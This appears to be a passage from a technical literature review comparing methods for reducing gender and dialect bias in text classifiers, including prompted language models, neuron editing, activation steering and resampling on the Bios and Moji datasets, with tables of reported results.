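Gemma2-9B was the most accurate of the 16 models at 74.6%, compared with 85.5% for the undebiased classifier that Leteno and colleagues trained on representations from Mistral. Two of the models scored below 30%, the accuracy they would have had by always answering "professor". Someone with plenty of labelled biographies would do better to train a prediction layer than to prompt one of these models, but all 16 are small, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable.

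Most of the methods above assume a prediction layer that serves one task. Balancing and loss penalties change how that layer learns, and removal methods usually train a new one on the edited representations. A prompted model has no such layer. Its last layer, often called the projection layer, covers the whole vocabulary and is used for every task, so editing it for occupation prediction could change the model's answers to unrelated questions. If a company offers the model only as an online service, users cannot edit it. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), from Google DeepMind, describes the set of remedies for such classifiers as incomplete. It adapts some existing methods and adds simple ones that work on the prompt.

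### Fairness instructions and self-debiasing

The easiest remedy is prefix prompting, which tells the model to be fair or gives it the role of a fair person. Self-debiasing prompts the model to explain which of the possible answers rely on invalid assumptions before it answers. DDP, the prompting method mentioned earlier, starts from a causal diagram of how the training data came to link group and decision.

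These methods can make a model too cautious. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* tested them on BBQ, a set of questions about people in short scenarios. When a scenario does not contain the answer, the model should choose "unknown". Self-debiasing raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on these questions from 54.5% to 87.7%, but lowered its accuracy on questions with a clear answer from 91.2% to 73.0%.

An instruction can also reduce bias in one kind of text and increase it in another. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, told three models to avoid bias when writing biographies, professor reviews and reference letters, and measured how unevenly the texts portrayed different groups as assertive. With ChatGPT, the instruction lowered this bias score from 50.7 to 29.9 in biographies but raised it from 24.6 to 37.6 in professor reviews. Averaged over all three kinds of text, the score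 rose slightly for ChatGPT and sharply for Mistral, and fell for Llama 3. The models are old and writing is a different task from classifying, but these results are a good reason to test an instruction on each kind of text separately.

### Choosing the examples

The examples in a few-shot prompt can be balanced, just as a training set can. One male and one female biography for each of the 28 occupations would take about 4,000 tokens at the median length, which fits easily into a current model's prompt.

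The evidence for balanced examples comes mostly from other tasks. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, where the model has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. Its answers were less fair when the examples matched gender stereotypes than when they were neutral or went against the stereotypes. But in tests with longer examples and new occupations, the bias after prompting always correlated with the model's intrinsic bias at 0.9 or higher, so the examples changed how biased the model was more than they changed which occupations it was biased about.

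Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, choose examples automatically. For each new record, they retrieve the most similar training records from the same group. The closest one, whose class they know, stands in for the new record, and they try out sets of the others as examples. They keep the set with the lowest value of

α × error rate + (1 − α) × parity gap

where α sets how much accuracy counts. They report better accuracy and fairness with four language models, but on tables of income and reoffending data. The method also needs to know each new person's group, and it aims at demographic parity, which suits Bios poorly.

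### Editing neurons

A neuron is one of the numbers that a model computes inside a layer. If some neurons carry much of the bias, fixing their values might reduce it without changing the prompt. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* proposes two ways to find such neurons, forward bias attribution (FBA) and backward bias attribution (BBA). Both work on the inputs to the projection layer:

1. Insert candidate words into templates such as "The gender of this [noun] is …" and keep the words that make the model most certain of a group. For Llama 3.1, these included "nurturing" and "cheerleader".
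2. Choose a bias measure *B*. For FBA, it is 1 divided by the entropy of the group probabilities, which is high when the model is certain. For BBA, the model predicts the word from the group, and *B* measures how much its predictions differ between groups.
3. Score every neuron by how much it contributes to *B*.
4. Set the neurons with the highest scores to a constant.

The score for neuron *j*, which normally has the value *h*ⱼ, is

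score(*j*) = *h*ⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂*B*(α*h*ⱼ)/∂*h*ⱼ dα

It adds up the neuron's effect on *B* as the neuron's value rises from zero to normal. The researchers fixed between 10% and 40% of the neurons. On a pronoun test, BBA reduced Llama 3.1's preference for stereotyped answers from 25.3 points to 1.0, while fixing randomly chosen neurons reduced it only to 19.7.

Editing many neurons could also damage the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) distinguishes "gender neurons", which respond to words like "nurse", from "general neurons", which contribute to gender bias but also support ordinary tasks.

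### The bi-directional attribution experiment on Bios

The researchers tested both methods on a reduced version of Bios with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They compared these methods with the three prompting methods, Auto-Debias (a fine-tuning method designed for models like BERT) and IG² (an earlier method that finds and suppresses biased neurons). The table gives accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

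| Method | Llama 3.1 accuracy | Pooled gap | RMS gap | Llama 3.2 accuracy | Pooled gap | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 72.44 | 6.05 | 28.50 | 71.47 | 4.50 | 25.61 |
| Auto-Debias | 72.31 | 6.14 | 28.43 | 71.78 | 4.29 | 27.29 |
| Prefix prompting | 73.72 | 7.30 | 28.85 | 70.47 | 5.38 | 30.88 |
| Self-debiasing | 76.46 | 5.54 | 25.87 | 70.70 | 5.44 | 30.23 |
| DDP | 77.11 | 5.72 | 30.41 | 54.92 | 1.20 | 29.08 |
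| IG² | 71.44 | 4.42 | 27.83 | 72.04 | 3.79 | 25.13 |
| FBA | 73.35 | 5.86 | 26.43 | 77.32 | 2.38 | 14.90 |
| BBA | 71.21 | 1.39 | 6.53 | 75.00 | 1.02 | 10.48 |

On Llama 3.2, as on Llama 3.1, DDP narrowed the pooled gap but widened the RMS gap. It also lowered accuracy on Llama 3.2 by more than 16 points, yet it would seem to have nearly solved the problem if judged only by the pooled gap. Auto-Debias also moved the two gaps in opposite directions on both models, but the changes on Llama 3.1 were less than 0.1 points.

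No prompting method worked reliably. Prefix prompting widened both gaps on both models. Self-debiasing narrowed both gaps on Llama 3.1 but widened them on Llama 3.2, so a fairness prompt that works on one model may fail on a closely related one.

BBA reduced the RMS gap far more than any other method. On Llama 3.1, it did so partly by lowering accuracy for women from 76.4% to 70.6%, while accuracy for men rose from 69.2% to 71.6%. On Llama 3.2, accuracy rose for both groups.

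Three details make these results hard to interpret. First, the paper defines the pooled gap as the difference in true positive rate between men and women. Calculated over all biographies, this would equal the difference in accuracy, which is 7.2 points for the unmodified Llama 3.1, not the reported 6.05. The researchers may have averaged over occupations first. The method of calculation matters for BBA on Llama 3.2, where the reported gap fell from 4.50 to 1.02 points but the difference in accuracy grew from 6.2 to 9.4.

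Second, the accuracies with and without BBA do not seem to be measured on the same biographies. Overall accuracy is the average of the men's and women's accuracies, weighted by their numbers, so we can calculate the share of men from these three figures. It is about 55% for the unmodified Llama 3.2 but 47% with BBA. Perhaps the researchers dropped biographies for which the edited model gave no valid answer, or the table contains an error.

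Third, BBA's RMS gap of 6.53 may be too small to be plausible. Even a perfectly fair classifier that recognized 70% of every group would typically show a gap of that size by chance on roughly 35,000 biographies with the usual mix, and a larger gap on fewer. The paper links to its reduced dataset but doesn't state its size. BBA looks promising, but someone should repeat the experiment on the full test set before anyone ranks it first.

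### Sentiment in tweets and reviews

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests whether a model labels the same message differently in two dialects. The researchers took 17,479 African American English tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' corpus and had a Gemini model translate them into standard English. Six language models then labelled both versions as positive, negative or neutral. Gemma 3 gave both versions the same label in 85% of the pairs, but Llama 3.1 70B did so in only 47%.

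Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with dialect. The researchers also translated the standard versions back into African American English, and their published rates imply how often a model gave the original and the back-translation the same label. Four models did so 91% to 97% of the time, but gave the same label across dialects only 78% to 85% of the time, so dialect made a clear difference for them. Llama 3.1 70B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 were unstable even when the dialect stayed the same, giving both versions the same label only about 50% and 46% of the time, respectively.

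The researchers' own remedy is activation steering. They calculate the average difference between a model's internal states for the two versions of 7,000 tweets, which gives a direction *v* in each layer. When the model reads a new text, they add this direction to its state *h* in four layers:

*h*′ = *h* + β × *w* × *v*

where β is the strength and *w* the weight of the layer. The table shows how often the labels agreed across dialects on 2,000 other tweets, in percent, with margins of error of 1 to 2 points.

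| Model | Unmodified | Fairness instruction | Examples | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 80 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 85 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79 | 83 | 84 | 83 | 86 |
| Phi-4 14B | 74 | 76 | 79 | 78 | 86 |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 73 | 74 | 74 | 75 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 55 | 57 | 58 | 57 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51 | 55 | 61 | 56 | 65 |

Steering scored highest on every model, though its lead on Phi-3 and Mistral was small. But the score measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that called every tweet neutral would score 100%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests changed by at most 2.5 points, but those tests don't measure whether the sentiment labels improved. We would need to test the steered models on tweets with known sentiment, such as those in Moji, before comparing steering with the trained methods.

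Like prompted models, conventional classifiers can treat the dialects differently. The researchers checked their translations with a conventional sentiment classifier for tweets, which gave both versions of a tweet the same label 81% of the time. When the labels differed, the standard English version got the more positive one about twice as often as the other version, although the translation may have softened some tweets.

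There seems to be no comparable experiment with groups of reviewers. *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* (2025) prompts models to classify the sentiment of reviews and then corrects the class probabilities. This evens out accuracy between classes, such as positive and negative, rather than between groups of people.

### Controls for prompted models

**Prompt wording.** A small change in wording can affect results as much as a debiasing method. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* asked models to choose the best continuation of a tweet. Phi-4 matched the tweet's African American English 40% of the time, but only 33% when asked for the "most likely" continuation. On a similar set of tweets, adding a fairness instruction changed the rate by only 2 points. Researchers should therefore test several neutral wordings and check that a fairness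 instruction does better than all of them. They should also check whether the baseline prompt already encourages fairness, as the one in *Audit Me If You Can* does by telling the model that it is "impartial".

**Refusals and invalid answers.** Suppose a model recognizes 60 of 100 female surgeons, mislabels 20 and refuses to answer for the other 20. It recognizes 70 of 100 male surgeons and never refuses. If researchers drop the refusals, the recognition rate for women is 75%, 5 points higher than for men. If they count refusals as errors, it is 60%, 10 points lower than for men. Counting them as errors is usually better because a refusal doesn't help the surgeon. Researchers should also report the refusal rate for each group.

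*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) avoids invalid answers on Bios by restricting Llama 3.1 8B's output to 25 occupation names. On a toxicity task with unrestricted answers, the paper had to drop only 4 of 182,176 comments. Valid answers can still be useless. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* reports a toxicity test in which four models had a parity gap of zero and an accuracy of 70.6%. That is exactly the share of harmless comments, so the models probably never answered "toxic".

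**Randomness.** Researchers usually set a model's temperature to 0 so that it picks the most probable token. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) could not do this for the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini because their temperature was fixed at 1. Such models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a comparison needs repeated runs.

A large language model may have seen the biographies in Bios during pretraining, because they come from Common Crawl, which is widely used as pretraining text. The original pages include the sentence with the job title that De-Arteaga and colleagues removed. Labelled copies of the test set are also public. A model that has memorized someone's job can predict it without relying on pronouns, so its gaps on Bios could be smaller than on new biographies. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but researchers could do so by testing the same model on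 biographies published after its training ended.

Changing the names is another partial safeguard. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) inserted different first names into the same 270 biographies for each occupation. Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified pastors more often when they had masculine names, and dietitians more often when they had feminine names. Only the names changed, so differences between men's and women's careers cannot explain these gaps, and memorization of the original pages is unlikely to explain them.

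## How results change with the mix of classes and groups

Moji's standard training set has one mix of dialects and sentiments, and Bios has one mix of genders and occupations. A debiasing method that does well on either may do so because of that mix. Researchers can check this by resampling the same pool of texts, changing how many they draw from each combination of class and group. In the earlier notation, this changes P(*y*, *z*) but not P(*x* | *y*, *z*).

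### Resampling to a chosen mix

Han and colleagues control the whole mix with a single number, α:

P′(*y*, *z*) = (1 − α) × P(*y*, *z*) + α × Q(*y*, *z*)

The parameter α sets the training mix P′, which equals the original mix P at α = 0 and the target mix Q at α = 1. Values above 1, up to 2, overshoot the target, so majorities become minorities. A training set of *m* texts contains *m* × P′(*y*, *z*) texts from each combination of class *y* and group *z*, drawn with replacement.

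The two targets are conditional balance and joint balance. Conditional balance makes the groups equally common within each class but keeps the classes at their original sizes. Women are about 90% of the nurses in Bios, so their share becomes (1 − α) × 0.9 + α × 0.5, which is 0.9 at α = 0, 0.5 at α = 1 and 0.1 at α = 2. Joint balance gives each combination of class and group the same share of the data, which is 1/56, or 1.8%, on Bios.

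Resampling can repeat texts but cannot create new ones. Han and colleagues trained on 30,000 biographies in their Bios experiments. At that size, giving every combination of profession and gender the same number of biographies requires about 536 of female rappers. The dataset has only 88, so each appears about six times.

Joint balance also causes problems beyond α = 1. Male professors make up 16.4% of the biographies, so at α = 2 the formula gives them a share of 2 × 1.8% − 16.4% = −12.8%. Han and colleagues replace negative shares with zero and rescale the rest. By their counts, this removes every professor and every physician from the training set at α = 2. Those two occupations account for 40% of the biographies, and the test set keeps the original mix, so a classifier trained this way could be at most about 60% accurate. The missing occupations probably explain part of the large drops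 in accuracy they report beyond α = 1.

### Four kinds of imbalance on Moji

Han and colleagues compared eight debiasing methods: downsampling, reweighting, adversarial training with one adversary (ADV) or several (DADV), FairBatch, EO-CLA, EO-GLB and INLP. On Moji, they varied the training mix in four ways and tested on the same 8,000 tweets, split equally among the four combinations of dialect and sentiment.

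| What varied in training | What stayed fixed | Which methods held up |
|---|---|---|
| Link between dialect and sentiment | Half the tweets happy | All except INLP |
| Share of happy tweets, 20% to 80% | No link between dialect and sentiment | Reweighting and EO-GLB in accuracy; the gap stayed between about 10 and 18 points for every model |
| Link between dialect and sentiment | 90% of the tweets happy | Reweighting and EO-GLB in accuracy; these two and downsampling in the gap |
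| Share of happy tweets, 10% to 90% | Strong link between dialect and sentiment | Reweighting and EO-GLB in accuracy; all except INLP in the gap |

Unequal classes mainly reduced accuracy, while a link between dialect and sentiment mainly reduced fairness. Reweighting and EO-GLB did best because they correct for both. Downsampling, as used here, and EO-CLA only balance the dialects within each sentiment, so a classifier trained on 90% happy tweets still leans towards "happy".

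This advantage depends on the test set. Reweighting trains the classifier as if all four combinations were equally common, as they are in Moji's test set. If 90% of the test tweets had also been happy, predicting "happy" more often would have helped, and reweighting might have lost its advantage.

Reweighting copes well with unequal classes, but tests on the standard mix alone would not show this. On that mix, it ranks seventh of the eight methods, with a distance to the optimum (DTO) of 27.7, although the leader, DADV, is only slightly better at 26.3.

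A balanced mix also does not guarantee the fairest classifier. The baseline without debiasing was less fair when half of the happy tweets were in African American English (AAE) than when 40% were, so some of the bias must come from something other than the mix.

### A different order on Bios

The ranking of methods changed on Bios, where the test set keeps its natural skew. When Han and colleagues varied only the gender mix within occupations, ADV and DADV were the fairest methods, and EO-GLB was less fair than EO-CLA. Accuracy was similar for all methods except downsampling, which left too little data. When they varied occupations and genders together, EO-GLB did best in the imbalanced settings. Reweighting did not lead in either experiment.

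Han and colleagues suggest that the adversaries did well because they do not use the class, so having 28 classes instead of two does not affect them. EO-GLB also has to even out the losses of 28 occupations, which makes its training harder. Han and colleagues argue that not using the class should hurt the adversaries on Moji, since equal opportunity compares groups within each class. The results with unequal classes fit this argument, but DADV had the best DTO of all on the standard mix.

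### Nearly empty combinations

Downsampling evens out the groups within each class and keeps the classes in their original proportions. If one combination of class and group has no examples, its class shrinks to nothing and every other class must shrink with it, leaving no training data. FairBatch can also fail when a combination is empty. Under joint balance on Bios, it stopped with an error at α = 1.75 and α = 2. By Han and colleagues' counts and formula, the training set at α = 1.75 has female attorneys but no male ones, and male nurses but no female ones. FairBatch compares the genders within each occupation, so it could not make the comparison for those occupations. Adding protected attributes makes empty combinations more likely, because each attribute multiplies the number of combinations.

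Downsampling also failed on a set of 2,883 Facebook posts with scores for valence (how positive a post is) and arousal (how intense its emotion is). To apply methods designed for classes, Han and colleagues sorted the scores into four bins. The correlation between predicted and true arousal was 0.00 with downsampling, compared with 0.63 for the baseline. They blame very uneven group sizes, which is a little surprising because 51% of the posts are by men and the bins were meant to be equal. Perhaps many posts had identical scores, which left some bins almost empty.

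INLP's advantage on valence looks less general in light of its arousal results. On valence, INLP raised the correlation with the true scores from 0.63 to 0.70 and reduced the difference between men's and women's correlations from 14.8 to 11.5 points, while the other methods changed that difference by less than 1 point. On arousal, for the same posts, INLP's ranking depended on the measure. It had the largest difference in correlation of any method (0.09, compared with 0.06 for the baseline) but the smallest difference in average error (0.03, compared with 0.08).

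### Changing the test set instead

Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, kept the training mix fixed and varied the test mix. They tested each method on the usual balanced version of Moji and on a skewed version with the same mix as the training data. For each test set, they tuned the methods on validation data with the matching mix. The table shows accuracy in percent and the RMS gap in points for classifiers built on BERTweet, an encoder trained on tweets. BTEO resamples the data to balance the groups within each class.

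| Method | Skewed test, accuracy | Gap | Balanced test, accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undebiased baseline | 82.5 | 37.2 | 72.5 | 35.5 |
| Reweighting | 79.0 | 13.9 | 76.3 | 13.9 |
| BTEO | 78.6 | 14.0 | 76.4 | 13.3 |
| ADV | 77.9 | 12.6 | 76.3 | 13.0 |
| DADV | 78.3 | 12.9 | 76.3 | 12.7 |
| EO-CLA | 78.5 | 15.4 | 76.9 | 15.2 |

All five methods lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on the skewed test set and raised it by about 4 points on the balanced one. The gaps hardly differed between the two test sets, as in Orgad and Belinkov's experiment on Bios. FairBatch and INLP gave erratic results, with INLP's accuracy varying by about 10 points between training runs.

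Kuzmin and colleagues explain the reversal with a small example. Suppose debiasing lowers the true positive rate of one group from 80% to 70% and raises that of another from 20% to 50%. The effect on the number of correct predictions depends on the sizes of the groups:

| First group | Second group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 150 | 50 | 130 | 130 |
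| 160 | 40 | 136 | 132 |

Debiasing raises accuracy by 30 points in the second group and lowers it by 10 in the first, so it lowers overall accuracy only if the first group is more than three times as large as the second.

The same arithmetic works for the real classifiers. These are the true positive rates on the balanced test set, in percent:

| Combination | Share of skewed test | Baseline | Reweighting |
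|---|---|---|---|
| Sad, standard English | 40% | 92.4 | 88.8 |
| Happy, AAE | 40% | 86.8 | 72.8 |
| Sad, AAE | 10% | 48.5 | 69.3 |
| Happy, standard English | 10% | 62.5 | 74.3 |

If all four combinations count equally, reweighting raises accuracy from 72.5% to 76.3%. If they are weighted by their shares in the skewed test set, reweighting lowers accuracy from 82.8% to 79.0%, almost exactly what Kuzmin and colleagues measured there. The test mix alone can therefore explain the reversal. Reweighting leaves accuracy unchanged when the two common combinations make up about 65% of the tweets.

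On the nine common occupations used from Bios, no method changed accuracy by more than 1 point on either test set. The baseline's gap was only 9.5 points, so there was less to correct. The skewed test set also does not quite match the training mix. By the published counts, women are 42% of physicians in the training set but 74% in the test set.

Later studies support the Moji result. In their later paper on selective debiasing, Kuzmin and colleagues found that four training-based methods lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points on the skewed test set and raised it by 2 to 3 on the balanced one. They also used a version of Bios with only nurses and surgeons, where 53% of the training biographies are of female nurses and 35% are of male surgeons. Debiasing lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points on the skewed test set and changed it by at most half a point on the balanced one. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs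 via Pre-processing* (2025) found the same reversal in simulated data. Its fairer classifiers performed worse than the less fair ones on biased test data, but better when the researchers removed the bias.

### Abstaining from uncertain predictions

A classifier can pass its least certain predictions to a person, which is called selective classification. To measure how well this works, Kuzmin and colleagues sort the predictions by uncertainty and calculate the error rate among the most certain 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. The area under the curve of these error rates is low if the classifier's mistakes are mostly among its uncertain predictions. The simplest uncertainty score is softmax confidence, the probability of the predicted class. The table uses a hybrid score that also reflects how unusual the text is. Lower figures are better, and they are comparable only within a column.

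| Method | Moji, skewed | Moji, balanced | Bios, skewed | Bios, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undebiased baseline | 392 | 1,300 | 369 | 285 |
| Reweighting | 503 | 954 | 377 | 284 |
| BTEO | 532 | 954 | 464 | 328 |
| ADV | 660 | 1,100 | 408 | 297 |
| DADV | 646 | 1,154 | 436 | 286 |
| EO-CLA | 560 | 1,023 | 525 | 396 |

Debiasing can damage abstention much more than accuracy. On the skewed Bios test set, BTEO lowered accuracy by less than 1 point but made the abstention score 26% worse. On Moji, every debiasing method in the table did worse than the baseline on skewed data and better on balanced data. Reweighting was the best debiasing method, or tied for best, in all four columns.

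Passing predictions to people can also change which method is fairest. Kuzmin and colleagues simulated this by replacing the most uncertain predictions with the correct answers. On the balanced Bios test set, EO-CLA was about as fair as the other methods before any predictions were replaced. With 15% replaced, it was much less fair than the other methods, including the baseline without debiasing. Reweighting was slightly less fair than the other debiasing methods at first but became fairer than them at about 20%. A company that plans to have staff review a fifth of its cases should therefore compare the methods at that level.

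The least confident predictions are not necessarily the most biased. In the selective debiasing paper, Kuzmin and colleagues used LEACE to edit at most 15% of the predictions. On the balanced Moji test set, editing the least confident predictions reduced the gap from 30.5 to about 23 points, while editing those that LEACE changed most reduced it to about 13, with similar accuracy. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates in fair classification, also gives little support to abstaining as a way to reduce bias. On five of its six fairness measures, the best methods never abstained.

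### Recognizing unfamiliar text

A classifier should also be less certain about texts unlike those it learned from. Kuzmin and colleagues mixed the test sets with five other collections, which included film reviews, newsgroup posts and questions. They measured how often a text from another collection got a higher uncertainty score than a text from the test set. Guessing would give 50%. They compared softmax confidence with DDU, a density-based score that measures how close a text's representation is to those of the training texts. The table shows these percentages for the balanced versions of Moji and Bios.

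| Method | Moji, softmax | Moji, density | Bios, softmax | Bios, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undebiased baseline | 76.6 | 95.4 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| Reweighting | 67.7 | 95.9 | 92.0 | 95.5 |
| BTEO | 69.3 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 94.9 |
| ADV | 70.4 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 94.2 |
| DADV | 68.9 | 90.0 | 91.9 | 94.8 |
| FairBatch | 60.9 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 92.6 |
| EO-CLA | 74.0 | 85.3 | 87.7 | 93.8 |
| INLP | 59.8 | 95.5 | 89.8 | 93.8 |

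With softmax confidence, every method made detection on Moji worse by 3 to 17 points, even though most improved accuracy on the same test set. Reweighting, BTEO and INLP did not make detection worse with the density score, but EO-CLA lost 10 points with that score and less than 3 with softmax confidence. On Bios, most differences were small with either score.

These cases were easy because film reviews and newsgroup posts look very different from tweets. The density score might do much worse on tweets from a different year, for example.

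### Whether other experiments agree

Reweighting has also done well in experiments on tabular data. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, used datasets such as Adult and COMPAS. They removed up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive examples, negative examples or both from the training data, which gave 100 different mixes, and left the test data unchanged. In a separate test, they changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, a bias that resampling cannot imitate. Many debiasing methods became much less fair or accurate as the bias grew, and ordinary logistic regression was often fairer than they were. Reweighting stayed stable, as did an adaptive form of reweighting and exponentiated gradient, which trains under a fairness constraint.

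Methods that remove group information seem to suffer more from a skewed mix. Akbari and colleagues varied the dialect mix within each sentiment in DIAL and found that removing dialect lowered sentiment accuracy more as the skew grew. They attribute this to the skewed sample, which distorts the estimate of how strongly representation and dialect are related. Accuracy may also fall for the simpler reason that when most happy tweets are in AAE, hiding the dialect hides some of the sentiment.

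*KINDER*, from November 2026, shows that results for these methods still differ by dataset. On Bios, INLP reduced the RMS gap from 16.2 to 14.9 points and LEACE reduced it to 14.5. On Moji, both widened it slightly, from 17.5 to 17.9 with INLP and 18.6 with LEACE. The paper's own method had the smallest gap on Moji (14.1) but a larger one than INLP or LEACE on Bios (15.2). The paper's Moji data may also have an unusual mix of happy and sad tweets. The baseline's accuracy is 80.1% but its F1 is only 74.7, and that difference is unlikely if the F1 is macro-averaged and the test set has equal numbers of each.

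Research on hate speech and toxic comments has found similar results. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that balancing groups and classes reduced a measure of individual unfairness in 75% of cases on the Jigsaw dataset but only 58% on Civil Comments. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) tested two methods on tweets with the original mix, in which tweets in African American English (AAE) were more often abusive and other tweets were more often normal. Both methods made dialect harder to predict but had little or no effect on the differences in false positive rates.

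*EMO-Debias* (2025) extends the result for undebiased models to speech recordings. As the researchers made the gender ratio in the training data more uneven, up to 1 to 40, an ordinary emotion classifier became steadily less accurate and its TPR gap grew.

### Which mix to report

A balanced test set is suitable for measuring bias, but a company that wants to estimate how many mistakes to expect, or how many cases its staff will have to review, should test on the mix of classes and groups it will encounter in use. If it tests only on balanced data, it may expect debiasing to improve accuracy and then find that accuracy falls.

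Researchers can serve both purposes by publishing the full table of true positive rates, which lets readers calculate the accuracy for any mix, as in the Moji example above. Abstention scores can't be calculated from this table and require a new test. The accuracy calculation assumes that the texts within each combination of class and group stay the same, for example that female surgeons write or are written about in the same way as before.

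It makes sense to report results for the original training mix, a balanced one and at least one with unequal classes, because the differences between reweighting and competing methods don't show up on the standard Moji mix. Researchers should leave out mixes in which the formula removes whole occupations, or report them separately. They should also tune each method on validation data with the same mix as the test set, because settings that look best on balanced data may lose too much accuracy on skewed data.

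## Why a gap closed on one kind of text can reopen on another

A classifier with almost equal true positive rates for men and women on one site may have quite unequal ones on another. A new mix of classes and groups cannot cause this on its own, as the earlier experiments with different test mixes suggest. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that each group's true positive rate stays the same for a fixed classifier as long as the distribution of texts within each class and group does not change. In the paper's simulations, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 as the class shares changed, while the demographic parity gap rose from near zero to over 0.2.

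If a TPR gap reopens, either the language within some class and group has changed, the labels mean something different, or the result is due to chance. It makes sense to check for chance first. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested decision-cutoff adjustment in eight settings, including lending and education. Five results showed notably large disparities, but each reversed when the researchers either required a minimum group size or fitted the cutoffs on separate data.

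### Different topics

Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of positive electronics reviews and 70% of positive book reviews, whoever wrote them. If men and women review the two products in the same proportions, the gap is zero. On a new site, electronics make up 80% of men's positive reviews but only 20% of women's:

men: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86

women: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74

The gap is now 0.12, although the classifier is equally good for men and women on each product. With two products, the gap is the difference between men and women in the share of their reviews that are about one of the products (0.6), times the difference in the classifier's recognition rate between the two products (0.2). A debiasing method trained on the first site would have had no gap to correct. The obvious remedy is to make the classifier better at book reviews.

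This explanation assumes that the groups have equal rates within each topic. To test it, researchers can calculate the gap within each topic, then recalculate the overall rates as if both groups had the same mix of topics. If the overall gap disappears, the difference in topic mix explains it. The topics need to be fairly narrow, since men and women may also review different kinds of electronics.

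A gap can also grow when a topic on which the classifier is less fair becomes more common. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, express the overall gap as the average of the gaps within each topic, weighted by each topic's share of the text. If the gap is zero for electronics and 0.2 for books, raising the share of books from 10% to 90% increases the overall gap from 0.02 to 0.18. They conclude that a classifier that is fair on every topic stays fair when the topic shares change. But their formula uses the same topic shares for both groups, so it doesn't cover the example above.

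Keeping a classifier fair is even harder on topics missing from its training data. In a test on images of simple objects, An and colleagues found that a debiased classifier stayed fair when large objects became more common, but not when it was trained only on small objects and tested only on large ones.

### Different signals of group and class

Removal methods and adversarial training both rely on signs of group membership in the original text, so they work on new text only if group membership shows up in the same way there.

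Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. In the training text, the first number indicates the writer's gender, so a removal method sets it to zero. The classifier labels a review positive if the second number is above zero. Among positive reviews, this number follows a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for both genders, so the classifier recognizes 84% of them. On a new site, the standard deviation is the same, but the average is 1.5 for women and 0.5 for men. The classifier now recognizes 93% of the women's positive reviews and 69% of the men's. Setting the first number to zero doesn't prevent this gap, because the gap comes from the second number.

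Reviews contain many signals that could shift in this way. In *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews*, Sikdar, Sachdeva and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the gender suggested by an Amazon reviewer's user name. It was right for 75.2% of individual reviews. In examples from a simpler model, "solid", "drive" and "game" were associated with men, and "cute" and "love" with women. "Drive" and "game" probably reflect the product, while "love" also expresses sentiment. A direction calculated from these reviews would therefore mix gender with topic and opinion, and could miss gender signals in restaurant reviews.

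Contests in predicting an author's gender give some idea of how well such signals transfer between kinds of text. *Overview of the EVALITA 2018 Cross-Genre Gender Prediction (GxG) Task* describes 50 sets of predictions on Italian tweets, YouTube comments, children's writing, journalism and diaries. No model exceeded 70% accuracy. Training on other genres lowered accuracy, though by less than the organizers had expected. *ABI Neural Ensemble Model for Gender Prediction* (2019) cites an analysis of an earlier contest. That analysis found that models transferred only between closely related kinds of text.

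These results are only indirect evidence about debiasing. A gender predictor may do badly on a new genre because the signals differ, or because the new texts reveal little about gender, and the second case would be harmless. Training on several kinds of text seems to help. In *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (2023), a BERT model trained on both Reddit and Tumblr generalized better than one trained on either site alone. Calculating a removal direction from several sources might help for the same reason.

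Researchers can check for a missed signal by training a new probe on the edited representations of the new text. If it recovers the group much more accurately than a probe on the original text does, the edit has probably missed a signal. But leakage is only loosely related to fairness, so researchers should also recalculate the edit with group labels from the new text and check whether the gap shrinks.

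The words that indicate a class can also change between kinds of text. "Unpredictable" is praise for a novel's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. Such a change usually lowers accuracy for everyone, and it opens a gap if one group uses the misleading words more often. Comparing the gap in reviews with and without these words would show whether they cause it.

### Different rating habits and cutoffs

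Suppose four- and five-star reviews both count as positive, and a classifier recognizes 95% of the five-star reviews and 75% of the four-star ones, regardless of gender. If five-star reviews make up 80% of women's positive reviews and 50% of men's, the classifier recognizes 91% of the women's and 85% of the men's. Hovy's finding that women give more positive ratings on Trustpilot makes this scenario quite plausible. Calculating the gap separately for each star rating would show whether the mix of ratings explains it.

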